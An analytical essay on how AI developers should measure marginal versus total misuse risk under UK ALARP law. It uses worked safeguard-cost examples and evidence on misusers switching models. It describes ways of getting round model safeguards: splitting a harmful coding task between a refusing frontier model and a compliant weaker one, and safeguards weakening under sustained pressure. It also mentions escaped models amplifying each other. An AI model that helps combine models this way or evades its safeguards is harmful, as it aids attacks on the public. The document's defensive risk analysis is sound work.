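Sempere thinks people should generally use Shapley values instead of marginal ones, though he admits that his enthusiasm is close to partisan. *Multivariate Markov-Switching models and tail risk interdependence* (2013) uses Shapley values to divide risk among the institutions in a financial system, and *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses them to divide it among the individual actions that lead a group of interacting agents to an extreme event.

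One weakness of the Shapley share is that it depends on how one counts the participants. Sempere shows this with a vaccination campaign in which the "government" could be one body or ten. Suppose that A and B are perfect substitutes and that A's developer releases a second, identical copy of its model. Each of the three interchangeable models now has a share of 0.30, so the share of A's developer rises from 0.45 to 0.60 and that of B's developer falls from 0.45 to 0.30, although the danger is unchanged. Treating each company as one participant avoids this, but someone has to decide to count that way.

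The share is also a poor predictor of a decision's effect. If A and B are perfect substitutes, A's share is 0.45, but withdrawing A while B stays on the market would prevent no attacks. The share divides responsibility for a joint outcome among everyone who contributed, whereas marginal risk is the predicted change in that outcome if one contributor acts differently and the others do not.

### Marginal to what?

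Writers on AI do not always mean the same thing by "marginal risk". GovAI defines it as the difference in risk from a baseline, and lists several baselines in use: human performance, an earlier state of the world such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. It considers marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their probability.

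The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses "marginal" for the risk that AI adds to a world without significant use of AI when all the attackers in a scenario make full use of it. In the example with 60 flexible attackers, that would be 0.90, the contribution of both models together. A company that compared A only with the 2023 world would get 0.72, and one that compared it with B would get 0.18. All three figures could be published as "marginal" risk.

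*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently say which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, and a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper warns that under a post-AI baseline, every new model may look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

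Suppose a company will release any model that adds less than 0.20 attacks a year to the current total. B adds 0.18, so it would pass. Now suppose four more models come out, each reaching another 20 would-be attackers who could not use any earlier model. Each also adds 0.18 and passes. Together the four add 0.72, as much as A did when it was the only model, but A would have failed the test.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a stable limit for tolerable risk before measuring increments against it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about shifting baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* goes further, saying that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. That is possible but does not follow from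 the method alone. Four equal steps of 0.18 are linear growth, and growth would be exponential only if each step were proportional to the existing risk. The paper's argument is stronger for models with published weights, since nobody can take those back if the accumulated risk turns out to be too high.

### Accidents, and the LessWrong calculation

In the misuse example, B reduces A's marginal risk because attackers can switch from one model to the other. An accident doesn't depend on anyone making that choice. Suppose that two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing the same one-off disaster. GovAI says that a second such model could double the probability of a loss-of-control event. The exact total here is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, slightly less than double. A's stand-alone risk is 1 percentage point, and its marginal risk is 0.99 percentage points. The difference of 0.01 percentage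 points is the chance that both models fail, in which case the disaster would have happened without A.

Adding more rivals lowers the developer's marginal risk only slightly. With ten such models, the total risk is 9.56%, and each model's marginal risk is still 0.91 points. When the chances are independent, a model's marginal risk equals its stand-alone risk multiplied by the probability that no other model causes the disaster. A rival therefore reduces that marginal risk by a large amount only if the rival is likely to cause the disaster itself.

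That condition was central to an exchange on the online forum LessWrong. The machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger had attacked the idea of marginal risk as an excuse for dangerous work. One of his arguments was that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should "naively" still be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, he thought, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

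A commenter replied with a counterexample. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, with a 10% chance that its system is aligned with human interests well enough to prevent catastrophe, including any that a later system might cause. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 99.2% = 89.28%. With two developers it is 0.9 × 96% = 86.4%, and with one it is 0.9 × 80% = 72%. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total, because most of the risk is already present with one developer.

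Krueger agreed that his estimate had been too naive for risks this large and said, correctly, that it works better for small ones. With three independent risks of 1%, the total is 2.97%, a third of that is 0.99 points, and each marginal risk is 0.98 points. The two men were also measuring different things. In the commenter's example, each developer's Shapley share is a third of 89.28%, or 29.76 points, while its marginal risk is 2.88 points.

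The commenter's example also shows that when the total risk is very high, a developer's marginal risk can rise as the total falls. If each developer's chance of building the dangerous system drops from 80% to 8% and nothing else changes, the chance of catastrophe falls from 89.28% to 19.92%, but the third developer's marginal risk more than doubles, from 2.88 points to 6.09. Its marginal risk was low in the original example because the other two were very likely to cause a catastrophe without it, so a developer that used this figure to defend itself would have a better defence the more reckless its rivals were.

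The commenter did not offer the calculation as a defence of any company. He accepted that it leaves out the possibility that developers will coordinate, and that one of them is more likely to refuse to cooperate when there are more of them. Krueger added that more developers could increase competition and encourage everyone to take more risks. In either case, the third developer would change what the first two do, and the effect of its entry could be well above 2.88 points.

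### Models that fail together

Krueger named a second reason why his naive estimate was too high. Developers use similar technology, so their failures may be correlated: if one model turns out to be unsafe, the others probably will too. For two models and a single disaster, the total is A's chance plus B's chance minus the chance that both fail. With a 1% chance each, there are three simple cases:

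- If the failures are independent, both occur together 0.01% of the time. The total is 1.99%, and A's marginal risk is 0.99 points.
- If half of A's failures coincide with B's, the total is 1.5% and A's marginal risk is 0.5 points.
- If both models always fail together, the total is 1% and A's marginal risk is zero.

Correlation has this effect only because the calculation treats two failures as no worse than one. That may be reasonable for extinction, but it is wrong for harms such as bad medical advice, where each developer's failure hurts its own users. The expected number of victims is then the sum of A's and B's expected victims, however strongly the failures are correlated, and B's presence does not reduce A's marginal risk unless B also takes some of A's users. Two failures could even be more than twice as bad as one. For example, GovAI suggests that several escaped models might amplify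 one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code.

Misusers can also combine models. GovAI thinks two risky models would probably give an attacker some additional benefit when used together. Suppose that the 60 flexible attackers in the original example use both models and succeed 2% of the time, while the other 40 still succeed 1% of the time. Total risk is now 60 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.01 = 1.60. Without A it would be 0.82, so A's marginal risk is 0.78, more than the 0.72 it had before B existed. The two marginal risks add up to 1.56, but the models together add only 1.50. Risk through the model also becomes harder to define, because the 60 attackers use A and B together and there is no obvious way to divide their attacks between the two.

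### What a rival's release shrinks

When misusers can replace one model with another, a rival's release can reduce the risk through the developer's model, its marginal risk and its Shapley share. The risk through the model falls only if misusers switch to the rival, whereas the marginal risk falls as soon as they can switch, because it depends on what they would do without the developer's model. The Shapley share falls less than the marginal risk because it averages the risk the developer's model adds over every order in which the models could be introduced, giving equal weight to the orders in which the developer's model comes first.

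The rival's release does not change the company's stand-alone risk, because the definition excludes rivals. Total risk stays the same if everyone who could use the new model already had an equally good one, and otherwise it goes up. The finance director who wants to drop the filter is right that the release has reduced the company's marginal risk, if enough misusers can switch, but it has not made the public any safer.

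If accidents are independent, a rival's release barely changes a developer's marginal risk unless the rival is very likely to cause the same disaster. If the models work better in combination, the rival's release can raise that risk. A developer that cites a rival's release to claim a lower marginal risk therefore has to specify the kind of harm, because the size of the reduction can't be interpreted without it.

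## One ALARP judgment worked on each reading

HSE's inspectors settle most ALARP questions by comparing a duty holder's controls with good practice, without any arithmetic. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as the standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in a relevant case. Approved Codes of Practice carry the most weight, because a court will find a defendant that did not follow one at fault unless the defendant shows that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE may also recognise its own guidance, published technical standards, guidance that a trade federation has agreed, and unwritten practices that the industry has clearly defined and established.

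Good practice is a minimum. Where an accident could hurt many people and good practice does not fully cover the circumstances, HSE expects the duty holder to follow it where it applies, look for further measures and adopt those that are reasonably practicable. A new technology may have no relevant good practice. Inspectors then work from what HSE calls first principles and compare the risk directly with the sacrifice, often using only common sense and professional judgment.

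A formal cost-benefit analysis, which expresses costs and benefits in money, comes last. HSE thinks it may help when major safety issues are involved, but does not accept it as the only argument for an ALARP decision. A duty holder also cannot use one to justify an intolerable risk, or to reject good practice without an alternative that is at least as effective.

HSE does not appear to have recognised any good practice for releasing frontier models. A developer would therefore have to argue from first principles, and in a dispute over an expensive filter, somebody would probably produce a cost-benefit analysis.

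### Whose costs and whose risks count

In its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, HSE lets a duty holder count only the costs it bears itself, and specifically excludes costs to members of the public. If a filter blocks honest biologists, their inconvenience would not count, except through any profit the developer loses when they cancel their accounts. If the filter also saves the developer money, the saving reduces the cost.

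HSE wants the analysis to count, as benefits of a measure, all reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community. A supporter of the total-risk reading could take this literally and argue that when a misuser moves from A to B, the public is in as much danger as before, so there is no reduction to count. But HSE's stated concern in this part of the checklist is that duty holders will underestimate the benefits, and subtracting the attacks that move to a rival makes the benefit smaller.

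The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the same Act at nuclear sites, is more explicit. It says in its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, that risks and sacrifices outside the duty holder's undertaking "are not valid in the ALARP balance". It gives the example of two neighbouring sites. When Site A argues that a further control is not reasonably practicable, it may not include Site B's costs of controlling the resulting risk on Site B's land.

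In the AI case, this would stop A's developer from citing attacks through B to lower the value it assigns to its own safeguard. The guidance is not quite conclusive, because ONR also tells duty holders to include outside risks that they can influence, and closing A does influence how many people use B. ONR can also consider the effect on a different duty holder's site as a "strategic factor" when it decides whether to grant a permission or take enforcement action. A regulator that followed this approach could find that A's developer had broken the law by omitting a safeguard, and still consider the effect on B when deciding how to respond.

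HSE's rule on measures that move a risk gives a different answer. In the example, 30 of A's 50 misusers can switch to B. Closing A to misusers removes the 0.45 expected attacks a year through A but adds 30 × 0.009 = 0.27 through B. If A's developer must subtract the added attacks from those removed, just as an employer that blows fumes into the street must subtract the harm they do there, the benefit is 0.18. The total-risk reading gives the same figure, because the two readings differ only over whether to subtract the 0.27.

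HSE says its rule covers risk that a measure transfers "to other employees or members of the public". This wording fits the fan case better than the models case, because when a misuser moves from A to B, a different company creates the risk but the same people are exposed to it.

The rule also applies only when the hazard stays the same. Fans, the platforms that project from a scaffold to protect pedestrians from falling objects, expose the scaffolders who install them to a risk of falling. HSE treats this as a separate hazard, and the employer must reduce the risk from it as far as is reasonably practicable. The employer should abandon the fans only if the scaffolders' risk, after proper controls, would still exceed the pedestrians'. A misuser who goes to B for help with the same weapon presents the same hazard, but one who gives up on pathogens and makes a bomb arguably presents a different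 one.

### Where the factors of 2, 3 and 10 come from

The best-known disproportion factors come from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE says that in its submission it suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. ONR attributes the figures to John Locke, a former Director General of HSE. HSE's nuclear directorate adopted them as a starting point, and its directorate for other hazardous installations used similar rules of thumb.

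These numbers do not bind a court, and HSE wants inspectors to decide case by case. Its checklist mentions factors from "upwards of 1" and describes factors above 10 as unlikely. In the checklist's worked example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over the plant's remaining 25 years, eliminating that risk is worth £9,283. With a factor of 10, it might be reasonably practicable to spend about £93,000, and a company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

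The gross disproportion test is disputed. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that a judge in *Quantum v Baker* called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review that the economist John Fingleton led for the government, recommended that the law instead require what is proportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers and to finalise any changes by the end of the year. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations.

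A definition for the nuclear industry would not apply to AI developers. But if the same thinking spread and the factor fell towards 1, the choice between the two readings would matter more often.

### The £300 million safeguard

Suppose A's developer can install a safeguard that blocks all misusers from the model and no one else. The safeguard costs £300 million a year, and preventing one attack is worth £1 billion. These figures are invented, as are the numbers of attackers and their chances of success.

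On the own-undertaking reading, the safeguard averts 0.45 attacks a year, a benefit worth £450 million. This exceeds the cost, so ALARP requires the safeguard whatever the disproportion factor.

On the total-risk reading, the filter averts 0.18 attacks, a benefit worth £180 million. It costs 1.67 times that, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. But with a factor of 2, the developer must be ready to spend up to £360 million, so ALARP still requires the filter, even if the finance director is right that most misusers would move to the rival.

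If the models are perfect substitutes, the own-undertaking figure remains £450 million, because A still has 50 misusers. On the total-risk reading, the benefit is zero because all 50 switch to another model, so no multiplying factor can make the safeguard compulsory.

| Reading and market | Attacks averted | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 1 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
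| Own-undertaking, 60 flexible | 0.45 | £450m | 0.67 | required | required | required |
| Total-risk, 60 flexible | 0.18 | £180m | 1.67 | excused | required | required |
| Own-undertaking, all 100 flexible | 0.45 | £450m | 0.67 | required | required | required |
| Total-risk, all 100 flexible | 0 | nil | none | excused | excused | excused |

With 60 flexible attackers, the two readings give different results only when the factor is below 1.67. Replacing gross disproportion with plain proportionality could therefore excuse the developer on the total-risk reading without changing the result on the own-undertaking reading.

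Even when A need not adopt this safeguard on the total-risk reading, it may still have to adopt a cheaper one. HSE expects duty holders to consider partial solutions when a full one is not reasonably practicable. Suppose a simpler filter costs £30 million and stops half of A's misusers, including 10 of the 20 who cannot use B. It averts 10 × 0.009 = 0.09 attacks, worth £90 million, so ALARP requires it on both readings, even with a factor of 1. If misusers had perfect substitutes for A, the simpler filter would avert no attacks either.

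### How many misusers would have to switch

The switching share is the fraction of A's misusers who would turn to a rival if A were closed to them. In the example, it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The developer can work out how high this share would have to be for the safeguard not to be required under the total-risk reading.

Let C be the yearly cost of the safeguard, V its benefit if nobody switched, F the disproportion factor and s the switching share. If B helps a switcher as much as A did, the benefit that remains is V × (1 − s). The law excuses the safeguard when the cost is more than F times that benefit:

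C > F × V × (1 − s)

Rearranging gives the break-even point:

s > 1 − C ÷ (F × V)

Here C is £300 million and V is £450 million. With a factor of 3, the break-even share is 1 − 300 ÷ 1,350, or about 78%, so at least 39 of the 50 misusers would have to switch.

| Disproportion factor | Break-even switching share | Misusers who must switch, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17 |
| 2 | 67% | 34 |
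| 3 | 78% | 39 |
| 10 | 93% | 47 |

Section 40 puts the burden of proof on the defendant, so the developer would have to show that the true share was above the line. An estimate that only just crossed it would probably not persuade an inspector. HSE usually expects anyone who claims that a measure costs too much to provide a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different assumptions. It warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A cost that exceeds the limit by less than that margin is not compelling evidence against the measure, unless the duty holder has already used the most cautious value.

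With a disproportion factor of 3 and threefold uncertainty, the cost would have to exceed nine times the benefit. This raises the break-even share from 78% to about 93%, or 47 of the 50 misusers.

Small errors in estimating how many people would switch matter most when nearly all of them would. If 45 of the 50 would switch, the safeguard is worth £45 million and costs 6.7 times its benefit, so the developer must still adopt it under a factor of 10. If 48 would switch, it is worth £18 million and costs 16.7 times its benefit, so the developer need not adopt it under the same factor. A difference of three people out of 50 changes the outcome, and the developer would have to predict their behaviour from very little data.

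### Putting a price on an attack

In 2003, HSE valued preventing a death at £1,336,800, drawing partly on research into road accidents. At that rate, preventing about 750 deaths is worth £1 billion, and preventing a pandemic that would kill a million people is worth roughly £1.3 trillion.

If an attack cost £1.3 trillion, V in the example would be about £600 billion. Even with a factor of 1, A could then omit the £300 million safeguard under the total-risk reading only if more than 99.95% of its misusers switched. For harms this large, the readings give different answers only when almost all misusers switch.

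The exact percentage is unreliable because there is no long record from which to estimate how many people will attempt such an attack with a model's help, or how often they will succeed. Engineers can at least test a chemical plant's valves and tanks, yet HSE acknowledges that the rarity of major accidents makes their cost-benefit analysis uncertain. Where the possible consequences are severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure.

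Multiplying the price of one death by a million also assumes that a pandemic is no worse than a million separate accidents, whereas HSE gives extra weight to deaths that occur together. Human extinction probably has no sensible finite price. Catastrophic risks can therefore rarely be priced this way. The calculation is more useful for showing how much a decision depends on the switching share than for deciding how much a developer should spend.

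### When both developers face the choice

So far B's developer has done nothing. Suppose that it can install the same safeguard, also for £300 million a year. Total risk then depends on what both companies do:

| Safeguards in place | Attacks a year, 60 flexible | Attacks a year, all 100 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One only | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the two models are perfect substitutes, the first safeguard averts no attacks, because everyone it blocks uses the other model, and adding the second averts 0.90 attacks. Together the safeguards cost £600 million and prevent £900 million of harm, so the pair would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. On the total-risk reading, however, each developer takes the other's open model as given and calculates that its own safeguard would have no benefit. ALARP therefore requires neither safeguard, and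 all 0.90 attacks still occur.

The result would be different if A already had its safeguard. B's safeguard would then avert £900 million of harm for £300 million. ALARP would clearly require it, and B's developer would be in breach if it released the model without it. But that release would also make A's safeguard useless, so A's developer could remove it. Neither developer would then be in breach, because a safeguard on one model would avert nothing while the other model had none.

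With 60 flexible attackers, the first safeguard averts 0.18 attacks and the second averts 0.72. With a disproportion factor of 2, ALARP requires the first safeguard even while the other model remains open, and then requires the second, which is worth £720 million. With a factor of 1, ALARP requires neither while both models are open. Gross disproportion is therefore enough to get both safeguards installed here, but not when the models are perfect substitutes.

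On the own-undertaking reading, each developer starts with a benefit of £450 million and both must act. If both comply, they prevent the full 0.90 attacks. If the models are perfect substitutes and only A's developer complies, it spends £300 million a year and prevents no attacks. Other arguments also bear on whether the two-developer result is enough to reject the total-risk reading.

A single company that owned both models would compare £900 million with £600 million and have to install both safeguards. ONR permits a combined ALARP case for neighbouring sites only when they belong to the same legal entity. The UK government has noticed a related gap in the nuclear sector, where duty holders do not currently have to consider how their safety measures affect other duty holders' programmes. It plans to have the Ministry of Defence oversee the risks of the whole defence nuclear portfolio and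 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority oversee those of civil decommissioning. Rival AI companies have no common owner or public body that could oversee their combined risks.

HSE could reach a similar result by recognising the safeguard as good practice for every developer. Before recognising a standard, HSE must be satisfied that it takes account of sacrifice and benefits. HSE does not specify how to count benefits that depend on several companies acting together, but for an industry-wide standard the natural comparison is between £900 million and £600 million. Once HSE had recognised the safeguard, neither developer could use its own cost-benefit analysis to reject it, unless it had another measure that worked at least as well.

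## When misusers would switch to a rival's model, and when switching is irrelevant

The finance director's argument depends on nearly all of A's misusers switching to B and doing as much harm there. Nobody has good data on whether people planning serious attacks with AI would do this. The available evidence comes from tests of the models and from studies of how people responded when they were blocked from other harmful acts.

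### What switching requires

GovAI lists three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's. Misusers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from using both models together. GovAI rates the first two conditions "questionable" and the third "unlikely".

The first condition fails if a would-be attacker does not realise that a suitable model exists, or picks a famous model over a more dangerous one. In either case, the safeguards on the famous model protect people even though a better tool for the attack is available. But this ignorance may not last. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI models released a public evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which records that the safeguards on Kimi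 K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A developer that publicly named an unguarded rival as its reason for dropping a filter would also be telling attackers about that rival.

On the second condition, GovAI thinks that switching is probably easy in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, could be relatively hard. Price is unlikely to be the obstacle. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Legitimate customers switch too. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank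 Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

Revolut has engineers who can set up a new model, but an amateur attacker may not. However, some developers of open-weight models also sell access to them online, so an amateur doesn't necessarily need special hardware. The second condition probably holds for most, but not all, misusers who have heard of the rival.

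### Using two models together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested the third condition in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They studied an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that complies but often isn't capable enough. Many harmful tasks contain a difficult part that looks innocent and an easy part that looks harmful. The attacker gives the difficult part to the capable model and the easy part to the weaker one.

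In one experiment, researchers tried to get models to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. They paired three versions of Claude 3 with five weaker open-weight models and tested them on 300 cases. To check that the gain came from combining models and not just from dividing the work, they also had each model attempt the task alone, both as a whole and in two separate parts. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

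Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Claude 3 Opus, and Mixtral 8x7B only from 25% to 31%. GPT-4, rather than human security experts, judged the results, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the test questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limitations but expect the finding to hold in more realistic conditions because some of the differences were large.

The experiment weakens the finance director's argument, because it shows that a rival's model can make A more useful to an attacker instead of replacing it. It also raises a problem for the engineers. Claude's safeguards worked as intended, refusing nearly all the openly harmful requests, but the combination still succeeded. A filter that checks one request at a time may therefore prevent less harm than its designers expect, on either reading of ALARP. Reviewing all of an account's activity might do better, since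 a series of innocent questions can form a suspicious pattern.

These models are now old. Jones and colleagues predicted that the problem would grow, because success rates generally rose with the ability of both models. But a misuser whose open-weight model can do the whole task has less need for a second model. The question is still open in biology. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists reducing the risk from attackers who can combine several models among the biosecurity organisation's priorities for 2026.

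### How far behind the alternatives are

GovAI's three conditions assume that the rival's model is as capable as the developer's own. Open-weight models are usually less capable than a new frontier model on the day it comes out. The research organisation Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives its previous estimate, from October 2025, as about three months.

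AISI measured cyber skills separately. In mid-2026 it gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

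AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these figures, so the lag of 4 to 7 months that it reports can't be used for the model in the original example, where the danger is a pathogen. AISI also says the figures do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jump in cyber skill that two closed models made in April 2026.

Other estimates support this caution. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, comparable overall to a closed model from December 2025 and comparable on cyber skills to one from February 2026. That put it about six months behind overall but only four on cyber. Epoch AI found the opposite pattern, with a general lag of four months and a longer one for cyber, which Barry reported in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two organisations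 used different tests, and Barry measured a newer model, GLM-5.3.

Estimates of how far even a single model trails the frontier depend on the test. AISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on short cyber tasks, while CAISI put it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap for open-weight models by almost a factor of two.

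The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because their developers are losing access to advanced chips and American companies are making their own models harder to copy.

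### The months without a substitute

Until open-weight models catch up, a misuser who needs the newest model's abilities can't get them from an open-weight model. If closed rivals also guard their models well, the developer's safeguard reduces total risk as much as it would if the developer had no competitors.

The worked example shows what this is worth. Suppose that A comes out first, that B arrives some months later without safeguards, and that would-be attackers make their attempts evenly through the year. A's safeguard still costs £300 million, and preventing an attack is still worth £1 billion. On the total-risk reading, the benefit in A's first year is:

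| Months before B arrives | Benefit, 60 flexible attackers | Benefit, all 100 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £180m | nil |
| 4 | £360m | £300m |
| 7 | £495m | £525m |

With a four-month lag, the safeguard's benefit at least equals its cost in both columns, so ALARP requires it even with a disproportion factor of 1. If all the attackers can use either model, the safeguard is worthless when B is already on the market, but four months without B are enough for its benefit to cover its cost.

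This calculation treats an attack as prevented if the attacker cannot make it during the lag. A patient attacker could wait for B, so the safeguard would only delay the attack. Delay still has some value. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before models with similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. By the time B arrives, A's developer may also have released a newer model with no equivalent. The finance director would then have a better case for dropping the filter on the older model than on the newer one.

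A rival that is months behind may also give its users less help. Let e be B's help to a misuser as a fraction of A's. If a share s of misusers switch, the safeguard keeps a fraction 1 − s × e of its original value. The break-even formula used e = 1. With a disproportion factor of 3, the safeguard is required unless s × e exceeds 78%. If B gives 70% as much help as A, the safeguard is therefore required even if every misuser switches.

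None of this applies to harms that don't need the newest model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone who wanted to do that didn't need a frontier model. A rival's model only has to be capable enough for the particular harm, and a model that is seven months behind can be.

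### What people do when somebody blocks them

Criminologists study whether preventing a crime in one place merely moves it elsewhere, which they call displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crimes harder to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. Of the 574 observations in these evaluations, 26% showed some displacement, while 27% showed that crime also fell beyond the project's target. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare gains with losses, when crime moved to other areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

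The 26% is the proportion of observations in which some crime moved, not the proportion of offenders who moved. Still, the review shows that complete displacement is a poor default assumption for ordinary crime.

A later experiment was less encouraging. Blattman, Green, Ortega and Tobón (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, randomly assigned 1,919 streets in Bogotá to eight months of extra police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Property crime appeared to move to nearby streets, although murder and rape may have fallen across the city. This would make sense if thieves, who want money on any street, look for another opportunity more often than people who attack in anger.

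Research on suicide prevention has found both partial and apparently complete displacement. *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis and colleagues, 2013) combined nine studies of barriers at places where people had repeatedly taken their lives. Deaths at those sites fell by 86% and deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%. Total deaths by the same method in the cities studied still fell by 28%, because so many had occurred at the protected sites.

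Sinyor and Levitt (2010) found that a barrier on one Toronto bridge reduced deaths there from about nine a year to none, but deaths by the same method across the city stayed at about 56 a year, so the barrier seemed to have saved nobody. With more years of data, Sinyor and colleagues (2017) found that the city's total had fallen after all. If researchers needed years to detect a change in 56 deaths a year, a developer has little hope of measuring how many misusers switch to a rival's model because of a safeguard against attacks that almost never happen.

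Suicidal crises are often brief, so an obstacle can delay someone until the worst has passed. But a person planning a biological attack may work on it for months, which leaves time to try several models. Terrorists are a closer comparison for such a person. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but led to more hostage-taking of other kinds. Switching chatbots is also much easier than switching from hijacking to kidnapping.

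We might also expect less switching because a model adds most to the danger when it helps people who could not succeed alone, and they may be bad at recognising which alternative would reliably help them. The studies of ordinary crime and suicide probably understate how many determined attackers would switch, but we can't tell from them whether the true share is 60% or 95%. In the worked example, whether the law requires the safeguard can depend on a difference of that size.

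### Knowing what the rival has released

Even if a developer could predict misusers' behaviour, it would still need to know what the rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. In GovAI's three-step assessment, the developer checks whether the rival's model has passed a dangerous level of capability, then whether that model's safeguards are equivalent, and finally whether lowering the developer's own safeguards would leave total risk roughly unchanged.

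At the first step, a developer may overestimate the rival's model. GovAI notes that companies struggle to assess even their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. To assess a rival's model, the developer may have to rely on published claims that are incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

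Kimi K3 shows how this could happen. On its release in July 2026, it beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of software that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A developer that relied on such rankings might have decided that an equally dangerous model was now available. But in the joint government evaluation, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser, it never gained full control over what the target computer runs, which was the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The evaluators call these results preliminary.

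Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, which members of the public can't do. A real misuser may therefore have to choose between a weaker model that complies and a stronger one that refuses, so the weaker model could be more dangerous in practice.

The error at the second step is to underestimate the rival's safeguards. A company may keep some of them secret, and different techniques can give equal protection. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested whether 52 models from ten major developers refused biology questions that they should not answer for the general public, and their results differed by more than 90 percentage points. But a company may also monitor accounts and ban users, which a test of refusals does not measure. Test results may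 also overstate protection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, a safety start-up, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

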